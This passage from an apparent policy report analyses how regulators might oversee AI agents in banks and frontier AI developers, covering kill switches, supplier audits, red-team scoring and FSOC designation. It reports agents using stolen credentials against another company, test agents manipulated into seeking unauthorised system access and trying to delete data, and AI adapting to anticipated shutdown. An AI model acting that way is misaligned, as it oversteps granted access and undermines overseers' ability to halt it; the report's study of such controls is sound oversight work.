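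The gap matters more as agents take on more important work. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC said in the spring that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". *The Diligence Wall* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic released ten ready-made finance agents 18 days after the new guidance, and argues that the timing was deliberate. Coincidence seems at least as likely, since ten products take longer than 18 days to build. Either way, banks could buy such agents before anyone had told them how to test one.

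### Filling the gap in the United States

The three agencies promised in April to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. More than seven months later, there was no sign of that request. But by June, examiners were already raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six unnamed people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

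State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC (2026) has also produced a framework for examiners, which covers the use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in lending, payments, fraud detection and market activities. It sets out how to sort uses by risk, test them and keep people in control. It also extends model-risk management to include some of what the April guidance left out. Banks can learn from a framework for examiners what to expect in an inspection, but it does not have the force of a regulation.

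Harker (2026), a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The harder problem may be using them. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Such policies might keep an examiner from objecting when an AI agent has too much access to a payment system but the bank has not yet suffered any loss.

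Banks may not be ready to shut down AI systems or report their failures. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 bankers, 72% of whom named kill switches or reporting AI failures as the area where they felt least prepared. CIMCON sells risk-management software and benefits from such findings, so the exact figure calls for some caution.

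A coalition of 26 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to do much more to regulate AI. Their letter, dated 23 September, warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", along with critical infrastructure and national security. Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that New York's Letitia James led the coalition, which included a Republican. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the letter with the approach of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

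The evidence in the letter came from technology companies. According to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with stolen credentials, and Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had reached the open web and done dangerous and unlawful things. No bank was among the victims, so the warning about finance is an inference, but a fair one, because an agent that steals a password from one company could also steal one from a bank.

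The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents with public findings, and safety decisions made by experienced people without a profit motive. They also asked Congress to preserve the states' power to oversee the industry. They have an obvious interest in keeping that power, since James enforces New York's RAISE Act. These requests all concern AI developers. A law based on the letter might help catch a dangerous model earlier, but bank examiners would still need a standard for the agents that banks build with developers' models.

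### The twelve sound practices

The most detailed international advice on such agents is in the Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June. The final version followed on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version still has twelve voluntary practices but includes more on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers than the draft did.

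Four of the practices concern the whole firm. Its board should align AI with the firm's strategy, make clear who is accountable, include AI in risk management, and adapt as the technology changes. The other eight cover a single use of AI over its lifetime. The firm assesses the risk, chooses a suitable model, checks the data, determines how well it can explain the results, tests performance, arranges human oversight, protects the system from attack, and manages its suppliers.

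The June draft suggests giving each AI agent only the permissions it needs for its task and its own identifier, so that staff can trace what it did. A second person might have to approve payments above a set value, or the agent might have no direct access to the payment system. The draft also proposes checking the people who oversee the agent, since those who approve everything it recommends may have stopped reviewing its recommendations.

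One case study shows why these controls are needed. DIGIT reports that during tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Without the tests, the insurer would have found these problems later and after more damage.

The practices are not binding, and the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that they were not written for the risks of frontier models, although some would help. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked supervisors not to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. Its members would have to meet those requirements, but the request has some merit because a control that suits a trading firm could be pointless at an insurer. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden nevertheless expects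 the practices to influence supervisors, and large banks would be unwise to treat them as optional.

Their greatest weakness is that a bank cannot inspect much of a model it buys. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that the documents developers publish about their models are generally not tailored to finance. If a bank cannot get enough information, the draft advises it to test more, confine the model to low-risk work or do without it. This gives developers who want banks' business a reason to disclose more. But a medium-sized bank has little bargaining power over a developer whose model all the bank's competitors use.

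### Overseeing the supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to letting financial regulators audit an AI developer. It gives them direct authority over critical suppliers, so they do not have to negotiate for access. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate suppliers as critical based on which firms rely on them, for what, and how easily those firms could switch. A lead overseer can then demand records from these suppliers. It can also inspect their premises and call for explanations from their representatives, which goes further than the AI Act.

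A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay up to about $550,000 a day, or $100 million in all, which is a sixth of the maximum fine it would face under the AI Act. Suppliers have 60 days to accept the overseer's recommendations or explain why they won't. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates but rejects the recommendations.

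If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend all or part of a service until the supplier deals with the risk. If necessary, they can also require banks to end the contract. This would be a real restriction for a developer with many European banks as customers.

The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use models through those clouds. An overseer can therefore examine how Amazon delivers Anthropic's models to a bank, but has no similar right to question Anthropic about how it trained them. Google is a partial exception because it builds the Gemini models and sells them through a cloud business on the list. The authorities update the list each year, so they could add a developer that sells directly to enough banks.

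The strongest power in the UK's regime for critical third parties applies to suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the other financial regulators can then make rules for the company's services to finance and direct it to take or avoid specific actions. If the company breaks the rules, they can prohibit it from supplying financial firms or set conditions on its services to them. The rules took effect in January 2025. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies, and that month Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies on which UK finance depends.

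The United States has the oldest of these laws, and its regulators can use it without a designation. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal regulators can examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The Federal Reserve used its authority over banks' suppliers to examine an Amazon cloud site in Virginia in 2019. The Act lists clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work among the services it covers. An AI agent that posts transactions to accounts seems to be covered, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot subscription is. To make banks stop using a supplier, US regulators would normally issue orders to the banks.

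No authority appears to have designated or examined OpenAI or Anthropic under any of these laws, but US examinations of suppliers are confidential, so outsiders might not know about one. Designation would be useful even without any order, because overseers can include a designated supplier in crisis exercises with banks, as the Financial Stability Board notes. Supervising a developer as a systemically important company would be a much larger step.

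Supplier oversight depends on how much financial firms rely on a company, largely regardless of how capable its models are, so it does not cover a dangerous model that no financial firm uses.

### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

Trading controls can work without any knowledge of the model behind an order. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to US markets to have pre-trade limits that automatically reject orders that look mistaken or would take a customer past a set amount. EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

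A rule does not guarantee that a firm's controls work. The SEC's rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC later fined Knight for inadequate controls.

Circuit breakers protect the market when a firm's own controls fail. US exchanges pause trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average. They also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The market-wide breakers operated four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

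Sarah Breeden has asked whether markets need an equivalent for faulty AI models. Her concern about speed is well founded. In June, Breeden (2026) told a central banking forum in Sintra that the length of the software tasks that the newest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The spring's advances in cyber models suggested that progress might now be even faster.

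Such a breaker would be harder to design than the existing ones, because everyone can see when a price has fallen 7%. To decide that a model is faulty, somebody has to recognise that errors at several firms have the same cause, which requires knowing which firms use the model and for what. Mistakes in lending or payments may not show up in any market price. A false alarm could also do damage, because it would take a working model away from every firm at once.

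### Danielsson's objection

In *AI and financial stability*, a presentation at a conference on banking supervision, Danielsson (2025) doubts that kill switches suit AI. An exchange can suspend trading and resume it later, but firms will come to depend on AI systems to function, so switching them off might cause more disruption than the original fault. Systems at different institutions also interact, and an AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

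The Financial Stability Board also describes graduated switches, which reduce a system's autonomy and hand part of its work to people instead of turning it off entirely. For example, an agent that starts to misprice loans could continue to prepare applications while staff make the decisions. The draft practices also call for exit plans for important uses of AI, with either another supplier or a manual way to provide the service.

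Both options require people who still know how to do the work. Danielsson warns that automation can erode junior jobs in risk and operations, and a bank would need the people who do those jobs. A plan to work by hand is of little use if nobody has done so for two years. A supervisor could check whether staff can still do the work by making the bank run the service without its agent for a day. Switching to another model is quicker, but a rival's model may make similar mistakes.

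The objection is much stronger for some services than for others. At Knight's rate of loss, almost any interruption to the firm's trading would have been cheaper than letting the software run. But shutting down a payment system for a day, which would hold up wages and supplier payments, might do more damage than an agent that misdirects one payment in ten thousand. Regulators could reasonably require a full kill switch for a firm's own trading and graduated controls for payments and clearing.

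Interactions between firms are harder to regulate. In the Flash Crash of 2010, many automated traders withdrew as prices fell, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. If a regulator switched off every trading agent during a panic, it would also remove any that were buying. Pausing trading for everyone avoids this, and automatic halts worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulations.

The prospect of a halt can also make people sell earlier, even without AI. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, it shut early on two of the first four days, and the authorities abandoned the scheme. If the broker or exchange holds the switch, the agent can't disable it but can still sell before someone uses it.

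Danielsson proposes that central banks commit in advance to lend or buy assets when prices fall by a set amount. If trading systems factored this in, they would be less likely to adopt strategies that pay off only in a deeper fall. But firms might take bigger risks because they expected a rescue. He also proposes direct links through which a regulator's AI could query a bank's AI about how it would respond to a shock. In addition, he proposes regular reports on which models firms use, recent updates and incidents. Rescue lending would help with a panic but not with an agent that keeps making the same error. The reports would help with both, and any circuit breaker for models would need them.

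### When a bank's agent goes wrong

Suppose that Larch, a US bank, has an agent built on Alder's hypothetical model, Heron. The agent works at Larch's brokerage arm, where it hedges clients' trades in US shares and moves cash to pay for them. One night Alder updates Heron, and the agent begins to misread a data feed. At 10:00 the next morning it starts selling shares in a large company that it should be keeping.

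Larch's pre-trade limits reject any order above $20 million and cap the agent's total sales at $300 million a day. The agent sells $5 million at a time, three times a minute, so no single order exceeds the $20 million limit. It reaches the daily cap after 60 orders, at 10:20, and the system rejects the rest.

The share price falls steadily by 8% over those 20 minutes, but the exchange does not pause trading. For a large company's shares, its circuit breaker responds when the price is more than 5% away from its average over roughly the previous five minutes. That average is falling too, so at this pace the price is never more than 1% or 2% below it. Investors who sold at the lower prices have lost money, and no control was meant to protect them from a mistake that moves the price slowly.

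The agent now wrongly concludes that it is short of cash and prepares several large payments. Larch requires a second person to approve any payment above $1 million, and that person refuses and raises the alarm. At 10:25 staff revoke the agent's access and have to take over the clients' hedges by hand. If too few experienced traders are left, Larch may have to turn away business for the rest of the day.

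The supervisors become involved only at this point. US banks must report a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*), but nobody broke into Larch, and its lawyers might dispute whether the rule applies. Once the supervisors know, the SEC can investigate the brokerage arm's controls, and the bank's regulator can keep the agent switched off until Larch has tested it properly. They would probably ask why Larch let an overnight update reach a trading agent without a test. The April guidance did not cover that, although the sound practices recommend contracts that require suppliers to give notice of changes.

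An order to Larch does not protect other banks, so regulators also have to examine Alder's service. Suppose they find that eleven more banks received the same update. They can warn those banks immediately and, if necessary, order them to stop using it. In Europe, if Alder were on the list of critical suppliers, its overseer could recommend that Alder reverse the update, and national authorities could eventually make banks suspend Heron. If Alder still refused, its customers outside finance would keep using the faulty version, and no financial regulator could stop them.

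## Could AI developers be supervised like systemically important banks?

Regulators supervise the largest banks more strictly than small ones because their failure can bring down other banks. There may be a similar case for stricter supervision of a developer whose model runs inside a dozen banks. Pranav Mehta of MATS Research, an AI safety research programme, has worked out in some detail what that could look like, but current US law would not let financial regulators impose it.

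### How the largest banks are regulated

Most of a bank's money comes from depositors and lenders, whom it must repay. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses. If a bank makes $100 of loans using $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, borrowers can default on $5 without costing depositors anything.

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators raised the capital that banks need. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the standards, called Basel III, which national authorities apply. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which an ordinary business loan typically counts in full and a safe government bond may count for nothing. A bank needs common shareholders' capital of at least 4.5% of this total, plus a buffer of 2.5%. It can use the buffer in bad times, but must then limit dividends and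 bonuses. Authorities can add a countercyclical buffer when lending grows unusually fast and release it in a downturn. The most important global banks need another 1% to 3.5%, depending largely on their size and their ties to other institutions.

Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined recession. The largest banks must write "living wills", which are plans for winding them up without a public rescue or a wider panic.

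### Mehta's safety buffers

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that existing AI rules and company policies mostly examine one model at a time, so nobody is responsible for noticing when the same danger builds up at several developers. The proposal starts with models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of experts with a response plan agreed in advance.

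Safety buffers would determine how much testing and isolation each model needs. The first of three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates a model's "blast radius", or how much damage it could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach on the same scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model. ECAR corresponds to a bank's risk-weighted assets.

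A model sealed off from everything else would have almost no reach, so its ECAR would be near zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold. The minimum would have to be fairly high, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during testing in July, and a score based on the reach OpenAI intended would have been much too low.

The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), adds up the time that experts have spent attacking the model:

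CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The independence score has a maximum of 1, for a tester with no ties to the developer. The access score is 1.0 for someone who can examine the model's weights and internal workings, 0.7 for someone who can retrain it, 0.4 for someone with a generous allowance of requests and 0.2 for someone using the ordinary public interface. Fully independent testers who spend 1,000 hours on the public interface get credit for 200 weighted hours, while 300 hours with full access count as 300. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders. The ranking seems sensible, but nobody has shown that an hour with full access is worth exactly five hours on the public interface.

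The third metric is an Alignment Robustness Score from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or give it unfamiliar tasks.

### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 of a developer's staff use. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and a persistent memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70 (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is 0.15 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.25) because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products.

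The central estimate of ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25. But the scheme uses the upper end of each range, so that a developer gains nothing by hiding information. That gives 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier.

Mehta attributes this result to the developer's failure to disclose fully which tools the model can use, which widens the range for autonomy. But the uncertainty about reach matters more. If autonomy is 0.70 and reach remains 0.25, the score is 5.25 × 10^25 and Model X stays in the top tier. If reach is 0.15 and autonomy remains 0.85, the score falls to 3.8 × 10^25 and Model X drops out of that tier.

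Three groups have tested the model:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X has had fewer than the 1,000 weighted hours of testing that the top tier requires. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions.

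The developer must therefore restrict Model X to an approved list of systems, suspend its access to the product pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. It must also arrange more independent testing before anyone reconsiders the model's tier. Without this testing requirement, the developer could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, roughly a month's work for nine people.

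Important models might also fall below the ECAR threshold. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, like most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would score below 2.5 × 10^25 with a reach of 0.25, even at maximum autonomy. That is less than half the top-tier threshold. Mehta specifies "effective" compute, which could account for better training methods, but provides no formula for the adjustment.

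### Watching the whole industry

The rules so far apply to single models. Mehta adds a stricter tier for "systemically important AI institutions", developers whose failure or compromise would have effects across the industry. A developer's buffers would then depend on its overall size and connections as well as on each model. The closest existing counterpart is the EU AI Act's category of models with systemic risk, but it applies to models, not companies.

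The clearinghouse would also look for weaknesses that developers share because they use the same training data, cloud suppliers, software tools or tests. If the same method of getting around safeguards worked on two developers' systems within a reporting period, that would trigger an alarm. This is the most clearly macroprudential part of the proposal, and the most useful to financial authorities, who worry about many banks failing in the same way at once. But Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements do not yet exist, and that bank regulators needed decades of reporting to develop theirs.

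Requirements would tighten when AI capabilities advanced unusually fast and relax when progress slowed. Officials would make the final decision, guided mainly by recent growth in total ECAR at the most important developers, measured over weeks or a few quarters. ECAR growth alone might not have revealed this year's acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. Mehta also uses scores on standard agent tests and any crossing of a danger threshold. A single dangerous test result could also trigger tighter controls on a model immediately.

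### How the scheme could fail

The most serious of the seven failure modes Mehta describes is that developers would improve their scores without reducing the danger. Banks did this with risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. Basel regulators responded by requiring banks to use a figure no lower than 72.5% of what the standard method produces. If the standard method produces $100 billion and the bank's model produces $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reports.

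The government could also abuse the system. It might use safety reports to spy on developers, press them to cooperate with intelligence agencies, or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's export control bureau as one possible recipient of the reports. The department used export controls against Anthropic in June, and whatever its motive, a developer might hesitate to send it a detailed list of its models' dangerous abilities. Mehta would limit by law how officials can use the reports, keep weights and user data out of them, allow court review, and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them.

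The other failure modes are more familiar. Companies could win over their regulators by lobbying and hiring them, or the cost of compliance could shut out small competitors. Development could move to countries with weaker rules, or strict rules could slow useful research and drive some of it underground. Developers might also rush to reach a milestone before the rules tightened, which is why Mehta prefers to tighten them gradually.

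### Capital absorbs losses, but testing does not

A bank's capital and its losses are both measured in money, so $5 billion of capital covers a $5 billion loss whether the cause was bad mortgages, fraud or a computer failure. Supervisors can therefore estimate how large a loss is plausible and require enough capital to cover it.

Testing hours don't absorb losses as a bank's capital does. If Model X broke into a payments program, the damage would be the same whether people had tested it for 588 weighted hours or ten times as many. Testing helps only if it finds a problem and the developer then fixes it or limits the model. The formula would give the same score to two developers that each recorded 1,000 weighted hours, even if one had found thirty ways around its safeguards and the other none. Nobody knows how many hours would cut the chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 1%. For some abilities,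 no amount of testing would reduce the risk that much, because more testing would only confirm that the model has them.

Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not necessarily safer and treats testing hours as a measure of how much remains unknown. The paper also points out that risk-weighted assets are estimates that regulators have still found useful. But banks report loan losses every quarter, so supervisors can discover that a risk weight was too low. AI developers have no comparable record, though the incidents of summer 2026 might be the start of one.

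Mehta acknowledges other differences between AI developers and banks. An auditor can use accounting identities to check a balance sheet but has no equivalent for checking a model's capability, and no market constantly reprices a developer's risk. AI also advances too quickly for supervision as slow as that of banks. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, but no equivalent rescue exists once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta recognises that the scheme might therefore create false assurance, and wants to test the measures in exercises before anyone relies on them.

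The controls are more convincing than the way models are scored, because cutting off a model's access to a product pipeline limits the harm it can do even if its score is wrong. Banks would also benefit from a tested plan for shutting down a model without breaking the services that depend on it, the equivalent of a living will. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause in some circumstances, but that a rewrite in February 2026 replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

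### Why US regulators cannot designate an AI developer

The United States already has a procedure for placing companies other than banks under bank-like supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate a "nonbank financial company" for supervision by the Federal Reserve under stricter standards. According to FSOC, the company's financial distress, or its size, connections or activities, must be capable of threatening US financial stability (Federal Register, 2026). Two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree.

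A large AI developer might well meet that description, but it would fail an earlier test. To be a nonbank financial company, it must be "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, which under the Act means that they account for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, earned $20 billion a year, it would need at least $17 billion from financial activities to meet the revenue threshold. Selling a general-purpose model to a bank does not make Alder a financial company. Federal rules treat some processing of financial data as a financial activity, so part of Alder's income from banks might count, but most of its revenue would come from elsewhere. Its assets would mainly be chips, data centres and software.

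The test therefore rules out designating any of today's leading developers as a whole. FSOC can consider subsidiaries separately, so if Alder set up a large lending or trading subsidiary, that subsidiary might qualify. The Federal Reserve would then supervise the subsidiary, but not the laboratory that trained Heron.

Even if Congress changed the definition, designation would be an awkward tool, because capital and liquidity rules protect against a company running out of money. They would do little about a model that can break into banks, although designation would also let the Federal Reserve examine the developer. The rules would better suit a different danger, described in a January letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter warns that AI companies have borrowed so heavily, through complex and opaque markets, that their failure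 could spread losses among lenders and cause a wider crisis.

FSOC has seldom used the power even on companies that clearly qualify. It designated three insurers and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in 2013 and 2014, and the last of these designations ended in 2018. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), written by the inspectors general who oversee financial regulators, found that FSOC selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. Its designations committee never met in that time, although its charter called for quarterly meetings.

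### What FSOC can do instead

FSOC's duty to look for risks is much broader than its power to designate companies, and covers risks that arise outside finance. The council can therefore study frontier models, collect information from regulators and publish warnings.

Under section 120 of the Act, FSOC can also recommend that financial regulators set stricter standards for an activity. For example, it could urge the banking agencies to write the missing guidance on AI agents. The agencies do not have to comply, and the standards would apply to financial firms, not to developers. If no financial regulator covers a risky financial activity, FSOC can recommend legislation to Congress.

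FSOC can separately designate systemically important payment, clearing and settlement systems. An AI developer does not operate one, but the Act lets supervisors examine outside companies that perform services essential to a designated system. If a clearing house used Heron to calculate what its members owed, its supervisor could probably examine that service at Alder. Like the existing oversight of critical suppliers, this power applies only if a financial institution uses the model.

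### The 2026 guidance proposal

In March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose new guidance on designation, as the U.S. Treasury announced. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, FSOC would first try to address a risky activity through existing regulators, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. It would then have to find that the benefits of designation justified the costs, and assess the company's likelihood of financial distress. The danger would have to be serious enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", a higher standard than in the 2023 guidance. The company or its regulators would also generally have up to 180 days to fix the problem, ten times as long as the suspension of Fable 5.

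Before the proposal, SEC chair Atkins (2025) argued in *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* that FSOC should weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely a firm is to become distressed, and warned that it otherwise risked more lawsuits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that both tests are consistent with the ruling in the case that MetLife, a designated insurer, brought against FSOC. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, objects that the proposal would make dangerous firms harder to designate. FSOC concedes that the new steps could delay action where designation would work better.

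The change matters less for AI than the dispute suggests, because developers already fall outside the designation power. The focus on activities has an advantage, since a rule for every bank that uses agents would address shared mistakes better than a rule for one company. The proposal also lists cybersecurity weaknesses and dependence on a few suppliers among the vulnerabilities that FSOC would examine. But it treats obstacles to economic growth as a possible threat to stability, and counts harm to a company's ability to innovate against designation. Both would probably weigh against strict treatment of AI firms even if Congress made them eligible for designation.

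FSOC had not finalised the guidance when CIGFO reported on 30 July. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes on the budget and minutes at FSOC's September meeting, but none on designation.

### The letter from Waters and Pettersen

FSOC's approach to AI has changed along with its approach to designation. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Phillips and Conner, 2024) notes that FSOC had identified AI as a "vulnerability" in the financial system. FSOC's minutes (2025) show that by December 2025 it had made an AI working group one of its four main areas of work, within a plan that included a "pro-growth agenda". The group's work came before the council again in July 2026, along with a briefing on four roundtables with industry (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026).

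Maxine Waters, the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, and fellow House Democrat Brittany Pettersen wrote to FSOC on 8 December 2026, two days before its meeting. They said that regulators had offered "remarkably little public analysis or regulations" on the risks of AI agents (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congresswoman Brittany Pettersen Urge Immediate FSOC Action*, 2026). They cited reports that agents had entered customers' accounts without authorisation, which had led large financial institutions to block outside agents. They also pointed to outages at major banks and recent breakthroughs in cryptography.

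Waters and Pettersen want the working group to focus on threats to stability, including reliance on a few AI suppliers, herding, collusion between algorithms and flash crashes. They also raise circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. They asked FSOC and its voting member agencies to reply in writing by 22 December on subjects including cybersecurity oversight and "systemic designations".

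The letter cannot compel FSOC to designate any company, and the 85% test prevents FSOC from designating a leading AI developer. FSOC could still tell the lawmakers whether it will recommend common standards for banks' AI agents, and whether it thinks Congress should give a financial regulator authority over the companies that build the models.

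## Who should hold the power to audit and restrict?

Congress would have to pass a law before any US financial regulator could restrict a frontier model. That law could instead give the power to someone else, such as a new AI agency, an industry-funded body, the courts or an international organisation. In the summer of 2026 the leading AI companies mostly favoured an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

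### An AI version of FINRA

The model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokers, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Brokers fund it, and the SEC supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI equivalent on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new Standards Body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, even if it was foreign or open-weight. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its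 developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the dangers became serious enough.

Thirty days might be long enough to find out that a model can break into a payments program, but banks would have little time to repair it unless the body also delayed the model's release.

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street firms and AI developers would set safety standards together. Officials had not decided who would pay for it, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

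OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. In mid-September both plans were still proposals, and neither body appears to have started work since. The Treasury's version had also changed. Gadinis (2026) describes it as reporting to a Treasury official in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which made White House support for any new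 regulator look doubtful.

### Can developers pay for their own regulator?

The Council on Foreign Relations article on these plans thinks a FINRA-style body could work. Two of its three authors held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list five problems that the designers had not solved:

- Independence. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the ratings. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but the public members can develop conflicts of interest too.
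- National security. Besides attracting spies, the body could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies if they controlled it too tightly, or miss dangerous capabilities if they stayed away.
- Legitimacy. Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
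- Access and talent. Developers currently decide what evaluators see, one release at a time, and most people who can test frontier models well work for private companies.
- Measurement. Tests become too easy, and their results soon go out of date.

Under one proposal, industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe". This would remove the worst conflict of interest if there were enough neutral funding. Government is the obvious source, but its money could bring political pressure.

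Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, raises a more basic objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). Steele accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but argues that they can never be all of it. Steele also worries about locking in a system that serves a few established companies and their investors.

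The history of FINRA's predecessor supports Steele. The National Association of Securities Dealers both ran the Nasdaq market and policed its dealers. In 1994 two outside economists noticed that dealers in many large shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, a practice that kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC, a public regulator, concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers and required it to commit $100 million to better enforcement.

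The SEC had that power partly because Congress expanded it in 1975, after earlier failures. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how authority over brokers and exchanges gradually moved from private bodies to the SEC. A new AI body would start without an experienced public regulator above it, so it would resemble the self-regulation of the 1930s more than today's FINRA.

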